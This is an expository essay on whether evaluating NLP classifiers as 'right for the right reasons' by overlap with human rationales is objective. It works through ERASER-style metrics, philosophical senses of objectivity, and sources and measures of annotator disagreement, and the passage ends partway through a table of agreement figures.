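# Whether judging a model "right for the right reasons" is objective, given that people disagree about the reasons

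## What it means for a model to be right for the right reasons

In natural language processing, a classifier is a program that reads a text and outputs a label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Researchers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of labels it gets right on texts outside its training data. Some also ask whether it reaches those labels for good reasons, and they call a classifier that passes both tests "right for the right reasons". To check the reasons, they commonly compare the words the classifier relied on with the words people marked as justifying the label. People often mark different words even when they agree on the label, so the comparison may not have an objective answer.

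The worry behind the second test is clearest when a model is right for a bad reason. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to sort posts from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It labelled 94% of the held-out posts correctly, but the words that drove one of its predictions included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples belonged to the atheism class. Removing the message headers did not fix the problem, because the classifier then used the names of frequent posters.

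Accuracy did not reveal any of this because the held-out posts came from the same collection as the training posts and carried the same headers. A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no real bearing on it. A classifier can rely on one without losing accuracy until the texts change, and the errors can then do serious harm. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) cites a hospital model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk in pneumonia patients. The pattern was real in the hospital's records because patients with asthma had received better care, but using the model to decide whom to treat first would have put those patients in danger.

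Newer systems have the same weakness. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes AI agents that learned to call a search tool whenever an irrelevant marker appeared in the question, even on maths problems where searching was useless. (A similar marker for a programming tool had almost no effect, so the habit does not always form.) In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied text classifiers that decide whether one sentence contradicts another. In a large training set for this task, the word "never" is associated with contradiction (odds ratio 2.86). To test whether models use such surface patterns, they removed them from the sentences without changing the relation between the sentences, and checked whether the prediction changed. Of the ten patterns tested, the language model BERT relied on nine and its relative RoBERTa on six. On sentiment data they found no such reliance. A correlation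 in the data can therefore suggest what a model relies on, but confirming it requires testing the model.

### From hint to answer key

A rationale is the set of words in a text that an annotator highlights as support for a label, which the annotator either picks or is given. The practice goes back to *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (2007), in which Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko tried to get more out of each hour of an annotator's time. Their texts were film reviews. For a positive review, they asked annotators to highlight words and phrases "that would tell someone to see the movie"; one sample rationale was "the romance was enchanting". Annotators did not have to mark every such phrase, and could skim plot summaries.

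Zaidan and colleagues used the rationales as an extra training signal. For each highlighted phrase, they made a copy of the review with that phrase deleted, and they trained the classifier to be less sure of the label on the copy than on the original. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. With rationales for only half of the reviews, it reached 91.7%. But the rationales did not contain all the useful evidence. A classifier trained only on the highlighted phrases did worse than one trained on the reviews with those phrases cut out.

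One member of the research team provided all of the training rationales. That hardly mattered for this purpose, because a hint is good if it helps the classifier, and a different annotator's hints might have helped as well. The team expected annotators to be impatient, sloppy and partial to certain kinds of evidence. A year later, *Modeling Annotators* (Zaidan and Eisner, 2008) presented a statistical model of how a given annotator chooses what to highlight.

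The original idea has an ambiguity that later work inherited. Zaidan and colleagues define rationales as the passages that significantly influenced the annotator's judgement, but their instructions ask for passages that would persuade somebody else, and these can differ. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) points out, citing the psychological literature, that people may have no direct access to the processes behind their own judgements, and can give convincing reasons even when an experimenter has secretly switched the outcome of their choice. It seems safer to read a rationale as a justification than as a record of what influenced the annotator.

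Ross and colleagues define a model as "right for the right reasons" if the rules it has learned generalise well and conform to what experts in the domain know. Fresh data can test whether the rules generalise, but checking them against domain knowledge requires experts. Their method uses the input gradient, which measures how much the model's output would shift if one small part of the input changed. An expert marks the parts of each input that ought not to matter. Training then minimises a sum of two main terms, one for right answers and one for right reasons. The first is the ordinary penalty for wrong labels. The second adds up the squared gradients at the marked parts, which penalises the model for being sensitive to them.

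They tried this on images of handwritten digits with a grey square added in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test. When the squares were marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reaches on images without squares.

Everyone would agree that the grey square is a bad reason, since the researchers put it there as a trap. In another of their experiments, neither of the possible reasons was wrong. They built tiny coloured images in which two separate rules both gave the right class: whether the four corner pixels matched, and whether three pixels in the top row all differed. The network learned the corner rule every time, until the researchers penalised it for using the corners and it switched to the other rule. For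 cases where nobody knows the right reasons in advance, Ross and colleagues propose training a series of models, each steered away from the inputs that the earlier ones used, and letting an expert decide which model's reasons are best.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) made human rationales a standard for scoring explanations. It is a benchmark, a shared collection of test data and scoring rules, that combines seven datasets with human rationales. The tasks include judging film reviews, checking claims against source texts, answering questions about a passage, and reading reports of clinical trials. The annotators varied a good deal. Two fluent English speakers hired through a freelancing site marked the film reviews. Three crowdworkers marked each passage in a sample of the question-answering data. Four medical professionals marked the clinical trial reports, with only one of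 them reading any given article.

The annotation rules varied too. In the dataset of sentence pairs, annotators had to highlight at least one word in each sentence if the two contradicted each other, but could highlight words only in the second sentence if the pair was neutral. Some datasets were meant to include all the evidence in a text, and others only enough to support the label. DeYoung and colleagues report substantial agreement between annotators wherever they measured it. They offered their scoring rules as a starting point.

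The field adopted the rules anyway. For example, *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds that evaluations in hate speech research still commonly follow ERASER. When several people have marked the same text, researchers usually keep the words that a majority marked and treat them as the gold rationale, the one set of words that counts as correct. In 2007 an annotator's highlighting was a training hint, so it could be incomplete or a little eccentric without doing harm. Now it is used as an answer key, and every model that departs from it gets a lower score.

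### How the scoring works

Suppose an annotator labels the sentence "The plot was dull and the acting awful" as negative and marks "dull" and "awful" as the reasons. A model that also predicts "negative" has the right answer, but it may not have the right reasons.

To find out which words the model relied on, evaluators next use an attribution method, which scores each input word by its influence on the output. Sun (2026) lists several families of these methods in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. Some delete or mask a word and measure how the output changes. Others use gradients or the model's attention weights, the internal numbers that govern how it combines information from different words. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, makes many altered copies of the text, records the model's output on each, and fits a simple model to the results.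 Different methods can give different scores for the same prediction.

The scores are continuous and the annotator's marks are not, so the evaluator keeps only the k words with the highest scores, which form the model rationale. k is usually based on human annotations as well. DeYoung and colleagues set it to the average length of the human rationales in the dataset. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023) multiplies the length of each sentence by the average share of words that annotators marked, which was around 30% to 33% in its three datasets. If the share is a third, k rounds to three for the eight words of the example. Suppose the top three words are "dull", "awful" and "acting".

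The last step is to compare the two sets. Requiring an exact match would be too strict, since one extra word rarely changes the meaning, and the standard measures all give partial credit.

- **Token-F1** starts from precision, the share of the model's words that the annotator also marked, and recall, the share of the annotator's words that the model also has. Here precision is 2/3 and recall is 1. Token-F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × (2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8.
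- **Intersection over union (IoU)** divides the number of words in both sets by the number of words in either. Two words are in both and three are in at least one, so IoU is 2/3. ERASER counts an overlap of more than 0.5 as a match, and this one passes.
- **AUPRC**, the area under the precision-recall curve, does without k. It uses the full ranking of the words, and is high when the marked words rank above the unmarked ones. If the order is "dull", "awful", "acting", the value is a perfect 1. If "acting" moves up to second place, the value falls to about 0.83 (computed as average precision), although the top three words, and with them token-F1, stay the same.

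These numbers depend on small scoring conventions and can change even when the model and the annotator stay the same. ERASER applies the IoU threshold to each unbroken stretch of text separately. In the example, "acting awful" is one stretch, and its IoU with the annotator's "awful" is exactly 0.5, but a match requires more than 0.5. Only "dull" therefore counts as a match, and the F1 score that ERASER builds from such matches is 0.5.

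### Two claims in one phrase

Researchers distinguish between an explanation's plausibility and its faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. An explanation can have either one without the other. For example, a system that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones may produce very convincing text that has no connection to how the model reached its label. Jacovi and Goldberg regard plausible but unfaithful explanations as possibly the worst case where explanations have legal consequences.

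Token-F1, IoU and AUPRC measure how much the model's rationale overlaps with the words annotators marked. This overlap is a stand-in for plausibility, since nobody asks the annotators whether the model's rationale is convincing. ERASER also has two measures of faithfulness, neither of which needs human rationales. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence when the evaluator deletes the model's rationale from the text. Sufficiency compares the model's confidence on the full text with its confidence on the rationale alone. Both are indirect because, as Sun notes, nobody can observe a model's decision process directly.

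DeYoung and colleagues found that, for one classifier of film reviews, the explanation that better matched human rationales was, by one test, less faithful to the model. Attention weights gave the ranking closest to the human rationales, with an AUPRC of 0.417. LIME reached 0.280, barely better than random scores at 0.259. But in the test of faithfulness, deleting the words that LIME picked out lowered the model's confidence more than deleting those with high attention weights (0.187 against 0.129).

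"Right for the right reasons" therefore combines the claim that the model relied on certain words with the claim that those words are the right ones. The first claim is about the model, and experiments could in principle settle it without asking anyone's opinion. The second is about the text and the task, and in practice only the gold rationale supports it. A low score does not show which claim has failed. The attribution method may have misidentified the words the model relied on, the model may have relied on words with no bearing on the label, or it may have relied on relevant words that the annotator did not mark.

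Some models remove the first of these doubts by design. In one type that DeYoung and colleagues tested, one component selects words and a second predicts the label from those words alone, so we know which words the prediction rests on. A version that never saw human rationales in training scored 0.920 for its labels on film reviews (as an F1 score averaged over the two classes), but the words it selected had a token-F1 of only 0.322 against the human rationales. Its labels were usually right, though it used largely different words from the ones people had marked. Whether its reasons were bad depends on how much authority the marked words have as a standard.

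That authority is hard to take for granted once other people mark the same text. Suppose two more annotators read the sentence about the dull plot. All three call it negative, and the model's top three words are still "dull", "awful" and "acting".

| Words marked | Precision | Recall | Token-F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull, awful | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| plot, dull, acting, awful | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
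| awful | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

A majority vote would make "dull" and "awful" the gold rationale, give the model a score of 0.80, and drop the other two rows from the record. That loss may not matter, since the third annotator may have been in a hurry and the second may have taken the instructions to mean whole phrases. But some differences look less like slips. In the pilot study of Zaidan and colleagues, two of the authors marked the same film reviews. One highlighted a passage beginning "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as a reason to call the review positive, and the other highlighted part of the same passage as a reason to call it negative. The review's own star rating could at least settle which label was right. There is no such rating for the words, so when people agree on the label but mark different words, it is unclear what would make one set of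 them the right reasons.

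## Conceptual arguments about what could make the evaluation objective

Whether an evaluation is objective depends partly on what "objective" means. *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity* (Douglas, 2013) distinguishes eight senses of the word and argues that none reduces to another. For rationales, four possibilities matter. The evaluation could be objective because repeating it always gives the same result, because competent judges agree, because there is a fact about which words support the label, or because a standard such as a guideline or a legal code fixes the answer.

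### Four senses of "objective"

Repeatability is the easiest of these to achieve. In Douglas's example, every grader of a multiple-choice test arrives at the same score once somebody has written the key. Token-F1 is repeatable in the same way, since two evaluators who use the same gold rationale, attribution scores and k will get the same number. But Douglas points out that a fixed procedure does not remove value judgements, because whoever designed it has already decided what counts and where the thresholds lie. ERASER's IoU threshold is one such decision. A procedure can also be repeatable but useless, such as a rule that the third word of every sentence is the reason for its label.

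Agreement between competent judges is a more demanding standard of objectivity. Judges can reach it independently or by arguing until they agree. Douglas thinks independent agreement is more impressive when the judges had few rules to follow, because they had more opportunities to differ. If annotators agree only because a long guideline specified what to mark, their agreement mainly shows that they can follow the guideline. Judges who agree can still be wrong if they share a bias, and somebody has to decide who is competent. Any fluent reader can probably judge a film review, but not every fluent reader can judge the clinical trial reports in ERASER. With hate speech, the people it targets might notice things that others miss.

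In the third sense, a claim is objective if it faithfully describes the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* discusses this conception first. A room may feel hot to one person and cold to another, but its temperature does not depend on how either of them feels. It is less clear that there is a comparable fact about whether "dull" supports the label "negative". "Dull" is a criticism only because English speakers use it as one, so any such fact would depend partly on people, but it could still be independent of any particular annotator. An annotator who marks "the" as the reason for a negative label has made a mistake, however strongly they feel about it.

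Douglas's list of senses of "objective" excludes any that nobody could check in practice. By that rule, anyone who believes there are facts about which words support a label needs a test for them. One possible test is to hide everything except the marked words and see whether other readers can still work out the label.

Finally, an answer can be objective relative to a standard. Whether a post breaks a platform's rule against slurs may have a definite answer even if people disagree about whether the rule is a good one. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that all ground truth in machine learning is relative in this way, because somebody had to choose the categories, the sources and the judges. In one of their examples, a classifier for the surface of Mars reached 74% accuracy with 14 types of terrain. The researchers then sorted the same pixels into 5 coarser types,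 and a new classifier reached 92%. Högberg and colleagues say nobody can tell which set of categories is right without knowing its purpose. People choosing a landing site for a rover, for example, would have to decide which distinctions matter.

Some standards serve a given purpose better than others, so the choice of standard is not arbitrary. But a score can be correct by its own standard and still be irrelevant to someone with a different purpose.

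### What supports the label and what moved the annotator

The word "reason" is also ambiguous. A normative reason favours an action, and a motivating reason is one that somebody acts on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it. If she introduces it because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company, that is her motivating reason, but it does not count in favour of the tax. People can also have normative reasons that do not motivate them. In an example from Parfit, somebody who has not noticed that a canal is frozen has a reason not to jump into it, but that reason does not influence them.

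An annotator who marks the word "dull" could be giving a normative reason for the label "negative" or their own motivating reason for choosing it.

If rationales are reports of motives, annotators who mark different words do not contradict each other, because each is describing their own motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) describes a crude form of subjectivism that has the same result in ethics. If "eating meat is wrong" only means "I disapprove of eating meat", then Jane can assert it and Eric can deny it, and both can be right. A majority vote over motives would show what moves most annotators, but not that the others were wrong. If rationales are instead claims about what supports the label, all the annotators are talking about the same text, and one of them could be wrong.

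One problem with treating rationales as reports of motives is that people are often poor at reporting their own motives. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position when asked for their reasons. Studies of "choice blindness", in which experimenters secretly switch people's choices, also suggest that people are poor at reporting their motives.

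The other problem is that researchers, according to Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues, typically give annotators the correct label and ask which words justify it. Because these annotators did not choose the label, they cannot report their reasons for choosing it. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues let their own annotators pick the label, partly because people are bad at explaining other people's choices.

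Neither problem rules out objectivity if rationales are claims about which words support the label. Suppose an annotator disliked a film because of its lead actor and then marked "awful" in the review. They have misdescribed their own motive, but "awful" is still a good reason to call the review negative.

The distinction applies to models too, since attribution methods try to find the model's counterpart of a motivating reason, and the gold rationale is supposed to contain the normative ones. Even a perfect match between them may not be enough. The encyclopedia's entry on reasons describes someone who runs into a burning house to help a trapped child, but only for praise and reward. The fact that they can help the child motivates them, but they do not respond to it as a moral reason. Similarly, a classifier may have learned to associate "never" with contradiction. In a pair of sentences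 where "never" creates the contradiction, an annotator would mark the word and the classifier would get full credit for relying on it. But the classifier would rely on "never" just as much in a pair where the word creates no contradiction. A match on one text therefore cannot show that a model uses a word in the right way, even if nobody disputes the gold rationale.

### How much authority the marked words have

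The simplest argument for treating human rationales as ground truth is that people already supply the labels. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) grant that it "makes intuitive sense" to treat people as authorities on the reasons too, but they find that human rationales can fail to work as intended.

A better argument is that other people can usually reach the right label from only the words an annotator marked as the reason for it. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) describes a test of this on two of the ERASER datasets, with 100 randomly chosen texts. Crowdworkers who saw only the human rationales labelled film reviews with 99% accuracy and answers to questions about a passage with 87% accuracy. So the choice of words is not just a matter of one person's taste. But the test only shows that the marked words are enough,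 and other words in the same text might have been enough too.

Other researchers doubt that there is always a single truth to find. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, accepts that one correct label makes sense for questions such as whether a picture contains a bird. It makes less sense when somebody asks a friend whether everything is OK and the friend says they are just mad at their agent, which could mean yes or no. Plank calls plausible differences of this kind "human label variation" and keeps "error" for things like slips of attention. She avoids "disagreement" because it implies that the different views cannot all hold.

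Plank draws on earlier work that reached similar conclusions. Aroyo and Welty argued in 2015 that annotators can have a range of reasonable interpretations. In 2019 Pavlick and Kwiatkowski studied judgements about whether one sentence follows from another, and found plausible variation in at least 20% of their data. All of this work is about labels, but the argument seems at least as strong for rationales, because a review usually has one overall verdict and can contain many reasons for it. The argument's weak point, which Plank acknowledges, is that plausible variation is hard to separate from errors.

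Perspectivism turns this into a policy for collecting data. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) distinguish a weak version, in which researchers consult several people and may then merge their answers into one, from a strong version, in which they keep all the answers through training and evaluation. By this definition, a gold rationale made by majority vote is already weak perspectivism. A strong perspectivist would compare the model with each annotator, or with the whole spread of marks. Muscato and colleagues favor the strong version for hate speech, where they think annotators can reasonably disagree about both the label and the words that support it.

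Perspectivism is most convincing where people's experience legitimately affects their judgement, and less convincing as a reason to keep every annotation. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, object that some of the variation in any annotation task is noise from sources such as lapses of attention and unclear guidelines. If we keep all of it, we give a careless annotation the same weight as a considered one.

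*What Human Rationales Tell Us about Machine Explanations*, by Sen, Samory and colleagues, makes a more specific critique, about rationales themselves. They think overlap with human rationales can help someone decide whether to accept a spellchecker's correction, but gives a moderator little information about sexism. For the harder cases they cite the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of "essentially contested concepts", such as democracy or art, whose proper use people go on disputing, often with good arguments on several sides. If sexism is such a concept, two annotators may read a post the same way and still mark different words, because they disagree about what sexism is.

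Sen and colleagues also draw on Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argue that people reason largely to justify themselves and to convince others. If they are right, annotators choose their rationales partly with an audience in mind. The same annotator might mark more words for a sceptical reader than for a colleague, and neither rationale would be false.

They still think some rationales are better than others. For the sentence "women are terrible drivers", they say that "women" together with "terrible drivers" is a sound rationale for calling it sexist, but "terrible" alone is not, because it leaves out the generalisation about women. They base this judgement on current language use and on how the researchers have defined sexism. In effect, they accept that a standard can determine which reasons are right. They object that evaluators rarely state the standard, and that the metrics ignore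 differences in importance. Suppose an annotator marks "not", "too" and "bad" in "He's not too bad". A model that picks "too" and "bad" gets the same score as one that picks "not" and "bad", although it has missed the negation.

### Does disagreement show that there is no right answer?

The fact that people mark different words does not by itself show that there are no right words. Philosophers have discussed the same inference in ethics since antiquity. John Mackie argued from moral disagreement to the conclusion that there are no moral facts, but he admitted that the conclusion does not follow directly. Scientists also disagree, and we usually attribute that to inadequate evidence. Mackie therefore needed the further claim that moral disagreement has a different kind of explanation.

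Disagreement alone proves little about whether a question has an objective answer, and medicine is a good example. Basile and colleagues collect values of Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. Kappa is 0.25 for grading slides of ovarian cancer and 0.29 for detecting ischemia (a shortage of blood supply) from recordings of brain activity. Specialists disagree about what the recordings show even though there is a fact about whether the blood supply is short.

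Disagreement would be stronger evidence that there is no right answer if it persisted under ideal conditions. The encyclopedia's entry on moral disagreement calls such disagreements "radical" and notes that it is hard to show that any real dispute is radical, because self-interest, missing facts or too little reflection can often explain it. For annotators, ideal conditions would presumably include clear instructions, enough time, the full context, and a chance to hear each other's arguments. A crowdworker who sees an isolated post for a few seconds has few of these.

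Some disagreements are also only apparent. One society may accept polygamy and another reject it, but both can be right if each is judging the practice only under its own conditions. Similarly, annotators who disagree can both be right if they have adopted different instructions without saying so.

The evaluation also doesn't have to be objective for every text to be objective for some. Enoch points out in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism* that moral realism is only the claim that some moral truths are objective, not that all of them are. Similarly, there might be a clear fact that "awful" supports a negative label but no fact about whether "acting" also belongs in the rationale.

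### When both annotators are right

Anna and Ben both call the earlier sentence "The plot was dull and the acting awful" negative, but Anna marks only "dull" and Ben marks only "awful". They mark no word in common, so token-F1 and IoU are both 0.

Kappa is even lower. Anna and Ben agree on six of the eight words, a raw agreement of 0.75. Two people who each marked one word in eight at random would agree on (1/8)² + (7/8)² = 0.781 of the words on average. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, so here it is (0.75 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781) = −0.14, meaning that Anna and Ben agreed less than they would have by chance.

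Anna's and Ben's marks do not contradict each other. Anna's mark implies that "dull" is enough to justify the label, Ben's implies that "awful" is enough, and both are true. They would conflict only if Anna also held that "awful" is not a reason, and she has not said so. Leaving a word unmarked would amount to rejecting it only if the instructions had asked for every word that supports the label, and in that case Anna and Ben would probably both have marked both words.

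The problem gets worse as a text contains more reasons for its label. Suppose it has m words that would each be enough to justify the label, and every annotator picks one of them at random. Two annotators then pick the same word with probability 1/m, so their average token-F1 is also 1/m. With four such words it is 0.25, although nobody has made a mistake. A majority vote can even produce an empty gold rationale, as happens if three people each mark a different word of "dull, slow and ugly".

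For one of their datasets, Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues asked annotators to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident of their answer. Someone who applied this literally to the sentence about the plot might mark nothing, because if either "dull" or "awful" is removed, the other still makes the sentence clearly negative.

The model's score then depends on which annotator it is compared with. If the model relies on "awful", it scores 0 against Anna and 1 against Ben. If it relies on "the", it rightly scores 0 against both. Redundancy therefore means that there are several right answers, of which a single gold rationale lists only one, but some answers are still wrong.

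One could reply that "dull" and "awful" are not interchangeable, since they criticise different things and a verdict on the whole film is better supported by both. The strength of this objection again depends on the standard. It is fair if the task is to find the best justification, but weaker if the task is to find a sufficient one.

Redundancy can also cause disagreement that does not fit the common division into noise and differences in values. Kraus and Kroll define noise as unwanted variation that hides the true label, and say that informative disagreement arises when annotators must draw on their own beliefs and experiences. They also allow for ambiguous items. But Anna and Ben have made no mistake, the sentence is not ambiguous, and nothing suggests that their beliefs differ. The division works better for labels than for rationales, because a review can have two good rationales but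 cannot be both positive and negative overall.

### Six sources of variation

Redundancy is one of at least six reasons why annotators might mark different words for the same label. The simplest is error, as when an annotator loses focus or selects the wrong word by accident. Unclear instructions are another, because one annotator might mark single words and another whole phrases, each believing that this is what the researchers asked for.

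People can also disagree about the reasons because a text is ambiguous or lacks context. If a reviewer calls an ending "unbelievable", one reader may take it as praise and another as a complaint. Both could still give the review the same overall label based on the rest of the text, but only one of them will count the word as support for that label.

The last two sources are easy to confuse. In one, annotators understand the concept differently. Kraus and Kroll give the example of deciding whether a text contains evaluative religious speech, where "Bless them!" could be religious or just an expression of sympathy. In the other, annotators share the concept but have different values. Suppose a review complains of "two hours of gore and lazy jokes", and two annotators who agree on what a negative review is both call it negative. The one who hates gore marks "gore", while the other, who enjoys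 it, marks only "lazy jokes".

Published lists of the causes of disagreement overlap with this one but divide the causes differently. Basile and colleagues name annotator fallibility, ambiguous and complex material, task difficulty, systematic biases, chance variation in judgement, and change in the phenomenon over time. Several of these would count as error here. They add that one object can legitimately be many things at once, which is the closest equivalent for labels to redundancy. Plank's list includes the possibility that several options are correct. Neither list was designed for rationales, but *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), which studies disagreement between legal experts, has a taxonomy with categories specific to marking them.

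The six sources make different predictions, so in principle researchers can tell them apart. The table gives what one would expect from the definitions.

| Source | Shrinks with better instructions? | Persists when the same person repeats the task? | Follows group membership? | Survives discussion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Partly, if the task becomes easier | No for slips; yes for a systematic bias | Not usually | No, people withdraw the mark |
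| Instructions | Yes | Usually, if people read them the same way again | Only if groups read them differently | No, once people compare their readings |
| Redundancy | Yes, if the instructions ask for every reason | Not necessarily; the person may pick another good word | Not usually | The marks may still differ, but nobody objects to the other's |
| Ambiguity or missing context | Partly; more context helps more than more rules | Not reliably; the reading may change | Yes, if one group knows the context | Often not, if someone can supply the context |
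| Different understandings of the concept | Yes, if they define the concept | Yes | Sometimes | Often |
| Different values | Little, unless they overrule the annotator's own view | Yes | Sometimes | Often |

Better instructions reduce several kinds of variation in annotators' judgments, including some that researchers might want to keep. Kraus and Kroll retell a warning about a team at UCLA that classified television programmes by their violence and concentrated on getting its coders to agree. The coders did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. They were agreeing on something that few viewers would recognise as violence. When stricter guidelines make variation disappear, the variation may have been confusion, or the guidelines may have replaced the annotators' concept with a worse one.

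Comparisons between groups are also hard to interpret. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues report a reliable difference between groups, but such a difference could come from different values, different understandings of the concept, or knowledge of different slang. Finding no difference between groups does not rule out differences in values, because people in the same group often want different things.

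Repeating the task helps separate stable views from slips, and Sen and colleagues ask whether the same person would give the same explanation twice. But repetition cannot distinguish slips from redundancy, because an annotator with several good words to choose from may also choose differently the second time. A more direct check would be to show each annotator the other's marks and ask whether those words would also justify the label. Anna would presumably say yes to "awful". An annotator who had slipped would want to change their own answer, and the annotator who enjoys gore would still say that gore is no reason to call the film bad.

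## How far annotators mark the same words

How much two annotators agree depends on how we count. Suppose again that one annotator marks "dull" and "awful" in "The plot was dull and the acting awful", and another marks "plot", "dull", "acting" and "awful". Both mark "dull" and "awful", and both leave out "the" (twice), "was" and "and", so they treat six of the eight words alike and their raw agreement is 0.75. But if one person marked a quarter of the words at random and another marked half, they would agree on half the words on average (1/4 × 1/2 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.5).

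Cohen's kappa, the agreement above chance as a share of the maximum possible, is therefore (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. The pair's token-F1 is 0.67. Anna marked only "dull" and Ben marked only "awful". Their raw agreement was also 0.75, but their kappa was −0.14 and their token-F1 was 0. So raw agreement alone doesn't show whether two annotators share their main reasons or share none.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement), where the expected disagreement is what we would get by pooling everyone's decisions and dealing them out again at random. The first pair disagree on a quarter of the words and would disagree on half by chance, so their alpha is also 0.5. For Anna and Ben it is −0.07. *ToxiSpanSE* (2023), a study of toxic language in comments on computer code, points out that alpha has the advantage of handling several annotators, missing annotations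 and partial agreement. Kraus and Kroll recommend Cohen's kappa for two annotators and alpha for larger groups in which not everybody has seen every item.

Both coefficients can be low even when raters mostly agree, if one answer is much more common than the other. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), raters agreed 95.57% of the time on whether a chatbot had referred to a relationship with the user, yet alpha was 0.101. Researchers often raise the same concern about rationales, because annotators usually mark a small part of a text. *ViHOS* (2023), a dataset of hateful and offensive passages in Vietnamese, uses F1 as its main measure of agreement partly for this reason.

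The worry seems overstated for rationales, because a low kappa on a long text with few marks mostly means that the annotators chose different words. If the sentence about the plot opens an 80-word review, and neither of the first two annotators marks any of the other 72 words, observed agreement rises to 0.975 and chance agreement to 0.9275. Their kappa is then 0.66, just below their token-F1 of 0.67. Anna and Ben's kappa becomes −0.01, just below their token-F1 of 0. As the unmarked text grows, kappa approaches token-F1, which ignores the words that nobody marked.

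### Agreement in published datasets

For six of the seven datasets in ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues report kappas between 0.62 and 0.85. Some of these probably overstate how far annotators agree with each other, because for three of the datasets, including the film reviews, they compared each annotator with a majority vote that the annotator had helped to decide. In the first section's example, the three annotators' average token-F1 is 0.78 against the majority rationale but only 0.58 against each other.

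The film reviews come from the collection that Zaidan and colleagues used in 2007, and two annotators marked new rationales for them. Against the majority vote, these annotators have a recall of 0.99, a precision of 0.69 and an F1 of 0.80. With two annotators, a majority presumably means the words both marked, which would explain the near-perfect recall. If so, about 69% of the words each annotator marked were also marked by the other, and their F1 against each other would be about 0.69 at most.

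For three other datasets, members of the research team marked some of the texts themselves and compared their marks with the existing rationales. They marked only 24 documents in the fact-checking data. Nobody measured agreement for the clinical trial reports, but DeYoung and colleagues expected it to be high because the annotators were doctors.

There is more evidence on toxic language, a broad term for rude or abusive posts. *SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021) was a competition to find the toxic parts of online comments. Crowdworkers took comments that others had already judged toxic and highlighted the words responsible. Kappa, calculated with each character as a separate decision, was 0.61 on an initial 35 posts and stayed above 0.55 on samples of up to 1,000. *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions* (Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues,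 2022) reports a kappa of 0.48 on 87 such posts, each marked by five annotators.

Results from other groups range more widely. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.55 for toxic words after three rounds of annotator training, using a version of alpha that gives partial credit when one person's marks contain the other's. *MUTEX* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.81 for toxic words in Urdu. *Modeling Subjective Assessments of Guilt in Newspaper Crime Narratives* (2020) asked people to highlight the passages behind their judgements of a suspect's guilt. Alpha was 0.16 when they judged how guilty the suspect seemed to them, and 0.08 when they judged what the article's author believed.

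Two hate speech datasets can be used to compare how far annotators agree on labels and on rationales. *HateXplain* (2020) contains about 20,000 English posts from Twitter and the social network Gab, which annotators sorted into hateful, offensive and normal. Salles, Vargas and Benevenuto (2025) built *HateBRXplain* from comments on the Instagram accounts of Brazilian politicians. Muscato and colleagues report alphas for both.

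| Task | Annotators per text | Agreement on rationales | Agreement on labels | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking claims against texts | 2 | κ 0.85 | not reported | DeYoung and colleagues |
| Toxic posts in Urdu | not reported | κ 0.82, α 0.81 | not reported | *MUTEX* |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 3 | κ 0.74 (with majority) | not reported | DeYoung and colleagues |
| Questions about a passage | 2 | κ 0.73 | not reported | DeYoung and colleagues |
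| Film reviews | 2 | κ 0.71 (with majority) | not reported | DeYoung and colleagues |
| Commonsense questions | 2 | κ 0.62 | not reported | DeYoung and colleagues |
| Yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles | 3 | κ 0.62 (with majority) | not reported | DeYoung and colleagues |
| Offensive comments in Portuguese | 2 | α 0.62 | α 0.75 | Muscato and colleagues |
| Toxic comments, 2021 competition | up to 7 | κ 0.55–0.61 | not reported | Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) |
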